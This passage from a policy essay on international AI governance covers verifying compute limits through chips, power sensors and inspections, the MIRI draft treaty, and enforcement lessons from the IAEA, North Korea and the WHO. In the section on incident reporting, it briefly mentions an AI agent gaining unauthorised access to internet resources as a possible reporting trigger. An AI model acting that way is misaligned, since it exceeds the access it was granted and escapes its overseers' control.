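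The companies' record is mixed. Time reported in 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied the EU to weaken parts of its AI Act while Altman was publicly calling for global regulation. The IPS Journal article similarly complains that executives at the Security Council meeting wanted a pause but were still rushing to build more powerful systems. It also objects that Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, was the only speaker from outside industry and government. That is slightly exaggerated, since The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) also mentions the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, but companies were prominent at the meeting.

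The companies' best reply is that none of them can slow down alone. A developer that paused for a year could lose customers, investors and researchers to its competitors, and the world might be no safer. Competition law can also make it risky for companies to agree to slow down together. Much like a state in the prisoner's dilemma, a company can sincerely want a rule for everyone and still race without one. German shipowners make a similar case for global emissions rules.

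The argument from competition excuses a company for not pausing, but not for neglecting less demanding precautions. Anthropic, for example, has promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Amodei told the Council that some competitors had agreed to do the same. A company that opposed outside evaluation would have a harder time blaming competition.

An AI body will need advice from these companies, but it can limit their influence over its decisions. The IPS Journal article points to the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention, under which members approve reports on each country by "consensus minus one", so the country under review can't block its own report. An AI body could apply the same rule to reports on a member's companies. The rule would be much less useful in a joint project like the one Forethought describes, because every member would own part of the company under review.

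## Can rivals check on one another without giving up secrets?

Inspectors could already confirm a good deal about a large AI data centre without learning how its owner's models work. They would find it much harder to show that a country has no secret sites, or to check what its armed forces do with AI. Those checks are also the most likely to reveal something a rival could use, a problem that has blocked many arms agreements.

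### Too little access or too much

Suppose Chinese inspectors visit an American data centre to confirm that nobody there is training a model above an agreed limit. The surest way would be to read the code and examine the model. But the code is among the developer's most valuable property, and a floor plan would help anyone who wanted to attack the building. If the inspectors can't go inside, they will learn nothing that would reassure the Chinese government.

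Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this trade-off is the main reason states seldom agree to limit their weapons. An agreement has to give the rival enough access to have a good chance of noticing cheating, but not so much that it gains too large a military advantage. Sometimes no level of access meets both conditions.

Their model shows how good that chance has to be. Leaving out a discount for future payoffs, a state will keep an agreement that involves no inspectors if:

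(λ + τ × (1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret weapons programme succeeds in a given period, k is the programme's cost, and G is how much better off the cheater would be if it succeeded than if it were punished. S is the two sides' combined savings from the agreement, which the rival can offer as a reward and withdraw. τ is the chance that the rival detects an unfinished programme with its own spies and satellites.

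With illustrative values of 10% for λ, 60 for G and 1 for k, cheating is worth 5. If the agreement saves 20, the rival needs a 17% chance of detecting cheating, but if it saves 8, the rival needs 58%. Spies and satellites might provide a 17% chance. To reach 58%, the state would probably have to admit inspectors, and what they saw could leave it weaker in a war.

Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in several periods. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed how weak its forces were, while France wanted them to be sure that Germany stayed weaker. The great powers agreed to limit large warships because they could check on those through espionage. Most American-Soviet agreements also covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own.

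In the 1990s, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive UN inspections. Coe and Vaynman conclude that Saddam Hussein's government did so because it feared the United States would use the inspectors' findings to overthrow it, not because it was hiding weapons. The fear had some basis, since American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspections to spy on Iraq. The obstruction prolonged suspicions that Iraq had weapons and, in their view, contributed to the 2003 invasion. If an AI developer turned inspectors away, outsiders would likewise struggle to tell whether it was hiding a forbidden training run or only protecting its trade secrets.

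### How nuclear inspectors work, and what they missed in Iraq

The IAEA has dealt with this problem for decades. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must declare all their nuclear material and let the agency check it. Operators keep accounts, and inspectors compare them with what they measure:

opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock = material unaccounted for

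If a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg, it should have 110 kg left. If inspectors measure 109 kg, 1 kg is unaccounted for. But measurements are never exact, and at a plant that handles 8,000 kg a year, a 1% error is 80 kg. The IAEA assumes that 8 kg may be enough for a bomb. Inspectors therefore also seal containers and install cameras, which show whether anyone has moved material between visits.

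Iraq joined the treaty in 1969, and inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material it had declared at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, and found the accounts in order. After the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq, and they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings the inspectors had never entered because Iraq hadn't declared any nuclear material there.

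The IAEA had checked that Iraq's declaration was correct, but not that it was complete. In 1997, its board approved the Model Additional Protocol to help inspectors find what states leave out. A state that accepts the protocol must also declare its uranium mines, its fuel-cycle research, its factories for centrifuge parts and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit at short notice, usually 24 hours, and take swabs that pick up tiny traces of uranium or plutonium. More than 140 states have brought such a protocol into force, but accepting one is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying its protocol in 2021.

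The IAEA is a weaker precedent for inspecting the strongest states. The Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't require safeguards in the five countries it recognises as nuclear powers, which include the United States and China. Both have accepted some inspections, but they can leave out sites that matter to their national security.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles comes closer, because it bound two superpowers. American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors did the same in Magna, Utah. They could check vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile but couldn't move freely around the factory. This worked because a missile is too big to leave unnoticed, which isn't true of an AI model.

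### What inspectors could look at

The UN's Scientific Advisory Board has published a brief on verifying frontier AI. According to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, the brief covers how developers train a system, what the system can do and whether its safety tests were done properly. Inspectors could approach these questions from several directions:

| Subject | What a check could show | What it could expose |
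|---|---|---|
| Chips | How many a country has, and where | The country's total computing strength |
| Data centres | A site's size, and whether its operator declared it | Its layout and defences |
| Power use | Roughly how hard the chips are working | When a developer is preparing a new model |
| Training runs | How much compute went into a model, and by what methods | Code, data and the model itself |
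| Model tests | Whether a model has crossed a capability threshold | Abilities that a rival could copy or exploit |
| Incident reports | What went wrong and how the developer responded | Security flaws that nobody has fixed yet |

Chips are a natural place to start because they are expensive and few companies can make them. Governments already have reasons to track them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that tools for enforcing American export controls could later help monitor an international agreement. In November 2026, the United States and nine partners agreed to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). China's foreign ministry responded that it opposed exclusive groupings. China may find it hard to trust a tracking system that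 the United States built to keep it from getting chips.

Inspectors can count chips to estimate what a country could do, but to find out what it is doing, they have to examine training runs or model tests, which contain the valuable secrets. They could help protect those secrets by reporting only whether a developer had complied. This would also avoid telling a leading state how close its rival is.

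### How big a site would they have to find?

Proposed limits on training usually count operations. Suppose the limit is 10²⁴, and a developer has 1,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100 chip. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume they work at 40% of full speed. The run would reach the limit after:

10²⁴ ÷ (1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

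With cooling, these chips might draw 1.4 megawatts, roughly as much as 1,000 American homes. Inspectors would therefore need to know about sites of this size, which are far smaller than the data centres that make the news. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives rough judgements of how hard it would be to find sites of different sizes. The table lists these judgements alongside the time each site would need at the same speed.

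| Chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Power | Finding the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 140 MW | Easy |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 14 MW | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 1.4 MW | Unclear |
| 100 | 9.5 months | 0.14 MW | Possibly quite difficult below this size |

The largest sites are easy to find but could pass the limit between monthly visits, so inspectors would have to monitor them continuously. Occasional visits might be enough for the smaller sites, if inspectors knew where they were.

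Better algorithms make a fixed limit weaker every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, close to the Epoch AI figure mentioned earlier. At that rate, a job that takes 1,000 chips 29 days would take about 111 chips the same time after two years, and about 12 chips after four. No inspectorate could search every building that might hold a dozen chips.

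Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven. An international body could keep lowering its limit in response, but the limit would eventually apply to computers that ordinary people own. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which classifies ways to verify and enforce compute limits, covers specialised AI chips and leaves consumer graphics cards to later research.

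### What is ready and what needs years

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, studied how states could oversee projects that use thousands of chips for several months. They divided the job in two: confirming that what an operator declares is true, and confirming that nobody is running a large project in secret. For this they described six "layers" of verification:

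1. security features built into the chips
2. devices that tap the data passing between chips
3. sensors that measure things like power use
4. programmes for whistleblowers
5. interviews with staff
6. national intelligence

They think each layer could eventually provide meaningful evidence by itself, so that an agreement could survive the failure of one or two.

The sensors would allow accounting similar to the IAEA's. Over 30 days, the 1,000 chips in the example could perform about 1.04 × 10²⁴ operations. If the operator's declared work adds up to 0.6 × 10²⁴, inspectors would ask about the rest. As with plutonium, the total would have a margin of error. If the sensors show only that the chips ran at 35% to 45% of full speed, the total is uncertain by about 0.13 × 10²⁴ operations in either direction.

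Inspectors could also rerun samples of the declared work on a small cluster that both sides guard, and see whether the results match. If 5% of the records were false, 60 random samples would be enough to include at least one false record about 95% of the time. The cluster could report only whether each sample matched, so the rival would never see the code. Engineers still have to solve some basic problems. For example, the same AI system tends to give slightly different results each time it runs.

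Estimates of when such methods could be ready vary widely:

- **Site visits** are possible now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds no technical obstacle to them, but notes that they take a lot of labour and can't monitor a site continuously.
- **Remote video inspections** of data centres are relatively established, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, while audits of the computing power that cloud companies supply to customers would be new.
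- **Whistleblower programmes and interviews** need little preparation. Baker and colleagues caution that nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state.
- **Taps, sensors and chip features** aren't yet dependable against a state that wants to defeat them. Baker and colleagues think they need substantial research first.
- **Chips that inspectors could monitor remotely** may take two to five years to develop to a standard that would deter a capable state, according to a 2024 estimate by Aarne and colleagues. Writing more than a year later, Scher and colleagues had seen no significant progress and still expected two to five years. Fitting the technology to existing chips might take another year or two.

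*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also cites a proposed scale for AI audits. The scale's highest level combines surprise visits, destructive tests on samples of hardware and continuous monitoring for deception. The researchers who devised the scale say this level isn't feasible yet.

These are experts' guesses about technology that mostly doesn't exist, and Baker and colleagues' report is a working paper that hadn't been formally peer-reviewed. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) made pessimistic assumptions about both the technology and the politics to guard against optimism. They examined five families of possible agreements, since what inspectors need to see depends on what states have promised.

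Some newer work tries to avoid equipment that one side must trust the other to build, because that trust is hard to establish. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chips, but Nvidia denied that the chips had any. Beijing is unlikely to rely on a monitoring feature that an American company designed into its chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead proposes monitoring the connection between a whole cluster of chips and the outside world, without a processor that both sides have to trust.

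That method doesn't cover clusters that inspectors don't know exist, which the paper leaves outside its scope. The most detailed technical proposals generally deal with declared sites, but the failure in Iraq concerned what the government hadn't declared. To find hidden sites, states would still depend heavily on spies, satellites and informants. *How to Catch a GPU* assesses only whether a method is technically feasible, not whether companies or governments would permit it.

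American and Chinese specialists have begun to work on this together. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that verification could widen the range of cross-border risks on which the two countries cooperate. The paper was published on 24 November, five days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

### A treaty with inspectors on site

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted an agreement that shows how much verification a long halt might need. It is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and other countries would join.

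Members would accept these limits on training:

- Nobody could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations.
- Nobody could add more than 10²³ operations of training to an existing model.
- Training with more than 10²² operations would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would check that the developer used only methods on an approved list.

People could keep using existing models, and the treaty's technical body could allow exceptions for safety tests, medical technology and self-driving cars.

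Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips at a declared site. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters, then update the register at least every 90 days. At the speed in the earlier example, 16 chips would need five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues assume faster, less precise arithmetic and get two years.

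Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared site. There they could use cameras, power sensors and reruns of declared work to check that nobody was training a forbidden model. If they couldn't be sure, the operator would have to switch the chips off. This would be a large operation but not unheard of, since the IAEA already uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

Because better algorithms would undermine the limits, members would also restrict research on more efficient chips and on better ways to train general-purpose models. Governments would keep track of researchers who had worked on these subjects, and American and Chinese officials could interview them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that inspectors could review the code and data behind training runs for signs of forbidden methods, but it assumes the vast majority of AI chips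 have already been located. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Enforcing these restrictions would also make inspections far more personal than the IAEA's, because they would concern what people know and study.

If one member suspected another of a breach, the draft sets out what would happen:

1. The accused government acknowledges the complaint within 36 hours and explains itself within five days.
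2. An Executive Council, at first made up of the United States and China, may order an inspection of any suspected site. The host must grant access within 24 hours. Inspectors could do this up to 20 times a year in each country.
3. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand closer monitoring, make the government give up hardware or call for sanctions.
4. As a last resort, members could sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or destroy them by military force. They would have to explain publicly what they were doing and stop once the threat had ended, and other members would promise not to retaliate.

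A state could leave with a year's notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters first. Even after that, members could attack a project there if they had credible evidence that it aimed at superintelligence.

The Council decides by consensus, so either the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites. The draft partly makes up for this by letting each of them gather its own intelligence and by requiring the technical body to share everything it learns with both. Other members would have no such protection. Their secrets would go to the two strongest AI powers, which could also amend the treaty without them.

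Scher and colleagues accept that no government is ready to sign such an agreement. They also admit that the United States would lose its lead, that sensitive information might leak and that authoritarian governments could gain new tools. But they think a race to superintelligence would be worse, and they suggest starting with smaller steps such as hotlines between Washington and Beijing.

### Military and intelligence systems

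Armed forces and intelligence agencies have the strongest reasons to keep inspectors out. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that eight days after Bessent announced the Trump-Xi understanding on human involvement in military decisions, neither government had explained how anyone would monitor it. According to The Straits Times, Bessent at one point referred only to "major" military operations, which leaves unclear whether the understanding covers smaller ones.

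A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but it can't show whether an officer or a program chose the missile's target. To find out, inspectors would need to study the targeting software and the orders that govern its use. They would learn a lot about how the other side plans to fight, and the next software update could make their findings out of date.

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that arms control for technology with both civilian and military uses depends on how easily outsiders can tell the two uses apart, and on how deeply the technology is embedded in both the armed forces and the civilian economy. AI is hard to control on both counts, because the same chips and often the same models serve hospitals, banks and armies. A check broad enough to catch military misuse would therefore also expose much unrelated information.

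Scher and colleagues' draft would allow lighter inspections at sensitive sites, with more automatic monitoring and less access for foreigners. They warn that other members may find this unfair. Lighter inspections could also leave the most dangerous systems with the weakest checks, as the national security exemption in the Council of Europe's convention already does.

Governments might have more success limiting the inputs to military AI than policing how soldiers use it. A cap on training compute could apply to military laboratories as well as companies, and measuring a building's power use from outside would reveal less than sending inspectors in. For decisions on the battlefield, each country would probably have to rely on its own spies and the other's self-interest. Self-interest may help, since neither army wants software to start a war by mistake.

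### The reports that governments don't receive

Incident reports should be the easiest information to share, because governments would choose what to send. But VOA reported that the channel the United States and China announced in September 2026 wasn't yet working in mid-November, and that the two governments still communicated mostly through direct contact between senior officials.

The two governments also lack much of the information they would need to send. In October 2026, Lee and Hedlin pointed out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no federal law specifically requires American AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Some states have reporting laws, but bills in Congress have stalled. A voluntary accord that technology companies signed at the White House in September doesn't require them to report to regulators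 either. The main federal centre for testing AI has a budget of $15 million a year, while its British counterpart has almost $90 million.

China's government has more authority over its companies but struggles to use it. Its internet regulator requires safety tests and protections against loss of control. But several ministries and agencies share responsibility for AI, and some lack technical staff. Lee and Hedlin note that many of the most experienced specialists work at private institutes, which can't demand access to a company's best models or its internal logs.

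The two sides would also have to agree on which incidents count. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group suggested that one trigger could be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would fit Triolo's description but might not be harmful enough to fit Chan's.

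Even under a strict reporting law, some incidents would go unreported, because developers see much less of how people use a model once anyone can download it. This matters especially in China, where many leading models are open. For models that companies run themselves, Lee and Hedlin recommend compulsory testing in both countries. In the United States, they also want an industry body or public agency to choose and pay outside auditors, so that the auditors wouldn't depend on the companies they check. Washington and Beijing could make these changes without admitting foreign inspectors.

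## What can a body do when a powerful state refuses?

A powerful state can refuse an international body by staying out, breaking the rules while a member, or leaving. Other governments can penalize all three, mostly through trade. None of the tools proposed so far would reliably make the United States or China stop a training run that its government wanted to continue. Even North Korea, a far weaker state, did not face UN sanctions until more than 13 years after nuclear inspectors first formally complained.

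### Staying out, cheating and leaving

A treaty does not bind a state that never signs it. India, Israel and Pakistan built nuclear weapons without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), so the IAEA had no treaty breach to report. Members can only offer an outsider better terms or deny it something it wants.

A member that cheats is in a weaker legal position than one that withdraws lawfully, because the other members still have the rights it granted them. They can demand inspections, suspend its benefits and refer the case to the Security Council. Lawful withdrawal may end those rights when the others most need them.

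Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a state leave if the state itself decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice and explain the events. A similar clause in an AI treaty would let a government leave because a rival seemed close to a breakthrough, which is the situation the treaty would exist to manage.

### How North Korea left

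North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but inspections began only in 1992. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, the agency's analysis soon suggested that the country had plutonium it hadn't declared. In February 1993, the IAEA demanded a special inspection of two sites. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the treaty. The agency's board referred the case to the Security Council, which asked North Korea to comply. In June, one day before the withdrawal was due to take effect, North Korea suspended it.

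A deal with the United States in 1994 achieved more than the referral had. North Korea froze its reactors and plutonium plant, and the United States promised to arrange for new power reactors of a different type. Inspectors stayed at the frozen site for eight years, although North Korea never let them establish how much plutonium it had made earlier. Then, in October 2002, the United States said North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment programme. The group supplying the reactors stopped the oil deliveries that were part of the deal, and the arrangement collapsed:

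- **12 December 2002:** North Korea said it would end the freeze.
- **22 December:** It began cutting the IAEA's seals and disabling cameras.
- **27 December:** It ordered the inspectors to leave.
- **10 January 2003:** It announced that it would leave the NPT the next day.
- **12 February:** The IAEA's board referred the case to the Security Council.
- **9 April:** The Council expressed "concern".
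- **9 October 2006:** North Korea reported its first nuclear test.
- **14 October 2006:** The Council imposed sanctions.

North Korea gave one day's notice that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because it claimed to be completing the withdrawal it had suspended in 1993. Its state news agency, KCNA (2003), said the exit had taken effect immediately and accused the IAEA of interfering. The treaty's members never issued an agreed statement on whether the withdrawal was valid.

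The referral achieved little partly because the governments involved didn't want it to achieve more. Russia thought it was premature, and American officials assured other states that it wouldn't lead to sanctions, at least not immediately, according to the Acronym Institute. Scoop's *DPR Of Korea* reported that ElBaradei, the agency's head, warned of a "dangerous precedent" but also described the Council as a focal point for diplomacy. Sanctions came only after another 44 months and a nuclear test. North Korea tested again in 2009, after expelling the inspectors who had returned two years earlier.

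The inspectors had spotted the problem within months. They could report it to the IAEA's board, and the board could tell the Security Council, but the IAEA could do nothing more. If the accused state were the United States or China, its veto would block sanctions, however clear the inspectors' findings.

In 2009, the UN Security Council tried to discourage states from leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It declared that a state remains responsible for breaches it committed before withdrawing, and encouraged countries that export nuclear equipment to reserve the right to take it back if the buyer withdraws. Exporters of AI chips could demand the same right, but they would struggle to recover chips from a government that refused to return them.

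### When the largest contributor leaves

On 20 January 2025, Trump ordered the United States to leave the WHO. The withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026, after a year's notice, according to the US health department's *Fact Sheet*. The CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) lists official reasons including the WHO's handling of COVID-19 and its failure to show independence from member states' political influence. The second complaint had some basis, given how the WHO had treated China in January 2020. If an AI body softened its findings to keep one great power cooperating, the other might leave.

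The United States gave the WHO $1.284 billion in 2022 and 2023, according to Health Policy Watch. That is about $640 million a year, more than the IAEA's entire regular budget. The WHO expected $750.9 million for 2024 and 2025, including $260.6 million in compulsory dues, and it confirmed that the United States hadn't paid those dues. KFF's *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization* reports that the WHO cut almost 3,000 posts, 22% of its staff, between January and June 2025. The year's notice gave the WHO little protection, because the United States stopped paying and recalled its personnel before the year ended.

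When the United States joined the WHO in 1948, it reserved the right to leave on a year's notice, provided that it paid its dues for the current year. The WHO says the United States still owes the money, and in its statement on the withdrawal (2026) it left the matter to its Executive Board. But the WHO has few options because it can't force a state to pay, and the United States had already left.

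The loss also reduced the reach of the WHO's rules. KFF notes that the revised international health regulations and the new pandemic agreement would not bind the United States. Argentina announced that it would also leave about two weeks after Trump's order. In January 2026, Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 more organisations and agreements, including the IPCC. The country was also due to leave UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, at the end of that year.

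An American exit could hurt an AI body more than it hurt the WHO. Most of the world's people, and therefore most outbreaks, are outside the United States. But a large share of frontier AI development happens there, so the body would lose access to much of what it was created to monitor, as well as a large part of its budget.

### Do institutions change what powerful states do?

In *The False Promise of International Institutions*, Mearsheimer (1994) argued the realist position that states put survival first and compete for power because no authority stands above them, each can harm the others, and none can be certain what the others intend. States sometimes cooperate, but he thinks their institutions mainly reflect the distribution of power and have "minimal influence on state behavior". On this view, an AI body would restrain the United States only where the United States had its own reasons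 for restraint. Mearsheimer still holds that states in anarchy "have no choice but to compete". India's World's *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy* quotes this line from his 2026 article of the same name.

In their reply, *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, Keohane and Martin (1995) agreed that states are self-interested and that nobody can enforce agreements from above. But they argued that states prepare for the worst partly because they know too little about their rivals, and that institutions can supply information. Institutions can also make promises more credible, help states settle on one of several acceptable deals, and show whether the gains are evenly divided. They pointed out that Mearsheimer had expected both NATO and the European Community to weaken after the Cold War, yet both were expanding. They also asked why governments would invest so much in institutions that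 didn't matter.

The two sides disagree less about AI than this exchange suggests. Keohane and Martin claim only that institutions matter in combination with power and interests, and they concede that an institution is useless when only two states exist and their interests conflict completely. An AI body could therefore help if Washington and Beijing both wanted restraint but distrusted each other, as in the stag hunt, but it could do much less if either was determined to win.

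American withdrawals offer some support to each side. The United States left easily when its government no longer wanted to stay. But Rubio and Kennedy (2026), the secretaries of state and health, described leaving the WHO as "freeing itself from its constraints", which suggests that the constraints had some effect. The United States has also left UNESCO and rejoined it twice since 1984. It remained one of the strongest countries throughout, so power alone doesn't explain those reversals, which depended heavily on who governed. Similarly, Ruggie (1995) noted that American policymakers supported the UN and European unification after 1945 despite opposition from realists at home.

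States comply with most treaties, as defenders of treaties often point out. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) argues that this doesn't prove much, because states may write treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway.

Suppose a country's companies would carry out ten large training runs next year, each worth $5 billion to them. A treaty that allows nine costs them $5 billion, and one that allows two costs them $40 billion. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the penalty needed to deter cheating has to exceed $10 billion under the first treaty and $80 billion under the second. Even if everyone obeyed the first treaty, we would have very little evidence that anyone would obey the second.

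Critics of enforcement, sometimes called the managerial school, think most breaches result from vague rules or a lack of money and skill, so help works better than punishment. Downs, in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, says they consider formal penalties almost irrelevant. Their view may be right for a small country that can't afford to test AI models, but it doesn't fit a government that understands a limit and wants to exceed it.

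A better answer to Downs and his co-authors is that undemanding treaties can become stricter over time. The Montreal Protocol became stricter, though the availability of substitutes for CFCs helped. Researchers have also tried to separate the effect of signing a treaty from differences between the states that sign and those that don't. In 2000, Beth Simmons found that governments which accepted an IMF rule against restricting certain currency payments tended to keep to it. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that much of the apparent effect arose because the governments that signed were already more likely to comply. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared more closely matched countries and still found an effect. Joining a treaty may therefore change a state's behaviour, but this evidence concerns currency rules, not weapons or national security.

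The useful measure of an AI agreement would be what developers gave up because of it. If they kept every promise but trained and released the same models on the same dates as they would have without it, the agreement would have achieved very little.

### Closing markets to uncertified countries

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues propose loss of market access as the penalty. An International AI Organization would certify countries rather than companies. To be certified, a country might have to license frontier models, the companies that train them and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. National regulators would deal with the companies, so developers wouldn't have to reveal their secrets to foreign inspectors. Two of the paper's authors worked at Microsoft.

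Members would refuse to import AI products from uncertified countries, including goods whose supply chains used uncertified AI, and could refuse to export chips to them. To keep their certificates, members would have to write these restrictions into their own law. Countries often prefer to let others bear the cost of sanctions, but under the proposal, a country that failed to enforce the rules would risk losing its own access. Trager and colleagues cite research suggesting that treaties with enforcement tied to trade or finance are the most likely to achieve their aims. Macron's idea of tying market access to the Paris Call and the ozone treaty's trade limits follow similar reasoning.

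Aviation shows how certification can work. The international aviation agency audits countries, but national authorities decide which foreign airlines may fly in. In May 2021, the American authority downgraded Mexico's safety rating, which stopped Mexican airlines from adding new routes to the United States. Mexico, which needed the American market, changed its aviation law and regained the rating in September 2023. In AI, by contrast, smaller markets would have to pressure the country that supplies much of the technology they use.

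An example shows why enough of them would have to act together. Suppose a safety rule would cost American developers $20 billion a year, and ten markets that insist on the rule each bring them $3 billion. Losing all ten would cost $30 billion, so the developers would do better to accept the rule. If four markets gave way, losing the other six would cost only $18 billion, and the developers would do better to refuse. Those six would then be going without American AI for nothing, so they would have reason to give way too. Trager and colleagues warn that a few key markets could set off such a cascade by leaving.

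The United States could also retaliate, as its threats before the 2025 shipping vote showed. The ban would be hard to enforce too, since customs officers couldn't tell whether an engineer had used an uncertified model to design an imported car. China's open models would be hard to ban because anyone can download them, but a ban on goods made with uncertified AI could threaten its much larger exports of cars and electronics. The ban would also make those goods more expensive for the countries that imposed it.

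Even a complete ban wouldn't cover models that companies don't release, such as the one involved in the Hugging Face break-in. A developer could stay out of the certified market and use its best system internally to do research or build its next system.

### Controlling the supply of chips

Cutting off a state's chip supply could restrict private development as well as sales. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips that Nvidia and its competitors design, South Korea makes most of the memory, and only ASML in the Netherlands sells the machines that print the chips' finest patterns. Because the supply is unusually concentrated, several countries could in principle restrain the United States as well as China.

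The Netherlands and Taiwan would lose a great deal by defying the United States. ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, had sales of about €28 billion in 2024, and Taiwan depends on American support for its defence. The United States also claims legal authority over many foreign products made with American technology, which lets it punish companies that defy it. It has used this power against China since 2022, and its allies have mostly adjusted their own export controls to match.

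China has shown that it can respond. In October 2025, it announced broad new controls on rare earths, metals that many industries need. Within weeks, it agreed to suspend them for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that would have extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. A government that uses chips as a bargaining tool in trade talks can't easily promise to restrict them only for everyone's safety.

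Cutting off chip deliveries also works slowly. If a country's stock of chips would have doubled in a year, a cut-off would leave it at the end of that year with half the computing power it expected, but no less than it had at the start. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests a way to control chips after they are sold. Updated software could make each chip lock itself unless it regularly received permission to keep working. A state that left an AI treaty would then lose the use of its chips without anyone collecting them.

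Whoever issued the permissions could switch off another country's AI industry, so China is unlikely to accept the system if an American company runs it. Hendrycks and colleagues mainly want chip controls to keep terrorists and small hostile states from getting powerful AI. They hope the United States and China will both support this, much as rivals have cooperated to secure nuclear material. This is a more realistic use of chip controls, but it leaves the United States and China, the two leading developers, free to continue building powerful AI.

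### Rewards for members

An AI body could make membership valuable by offering compute, access to models or help with safety tests. North Korea's 1994 deal shows that rewards can work where a referral has failed, but also how they can go wrong. The promised reactors fell behind schedule. The first was due in 2003, but builders did not pour its concrete until August 2002. By then, the United States suspected that North Korea was secretly building a second nuclear programme while taking the rewards.

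The body can take back some kinds of reward but not others. A member that leaves could lose access to shared cloud computing the same day, but it would keep any model it had already downloaded. Renting out computing power therefore gives the body more influence than giving away models or chips.

Rewards would appeal most to countries without frontier developers. The United States and China already have most of what a club could share, and they would have to supply much of it. The main exception is advanced chips, which China wants and the United States could offer in exchange for inspections. That would be a powerful offer, but only the United States could make it, and Trump has already objected to sharing technology with a rival.

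### Starting without the leaders

Middle powers could begin by agreeing among themselves to share testers, set a standard for what a safe model must do, and refuse to buy models that fail it. Some companies might then apply the same standard everywhere, because maintaining two versions is expensive. Trager and colleagues point to the EU's data protection law, which led Apple, Google and others to change their privacy policies and influenced regulation in at least 120 countries. The coalition loses little as long as the companies prefer to adapt, but much more if they or their governments decide to fight.

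The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines is a precedent for going ahead without the most powerful states. Canada, Norway and others negotiated it without the United States, China or Russia, and more than 160 states joined. Trade in these mines almost disappeared, and many states outside the treaty stopped making them. But Finland, which led the AI call with Norway, left the treaty in January 2026 because it feared Russia. A middle power can sincerely support a global rule and still abandon it when its own security seems at risk.

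The coalition's rules might also miss military AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that middle powers frequently exempt defence and national security from their AI laws. AI systems used for those purposes fall under separate rules that are often unpublished, so even coalition members might not know what their partners allow.

Governments could also write a treaty that takes effect only when rivals join, so that neither the United States nor China would have to restrain itself alone after signing. This would remove the main obstacle to cooperation in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma it would only delay cheating until the treaty was in force.

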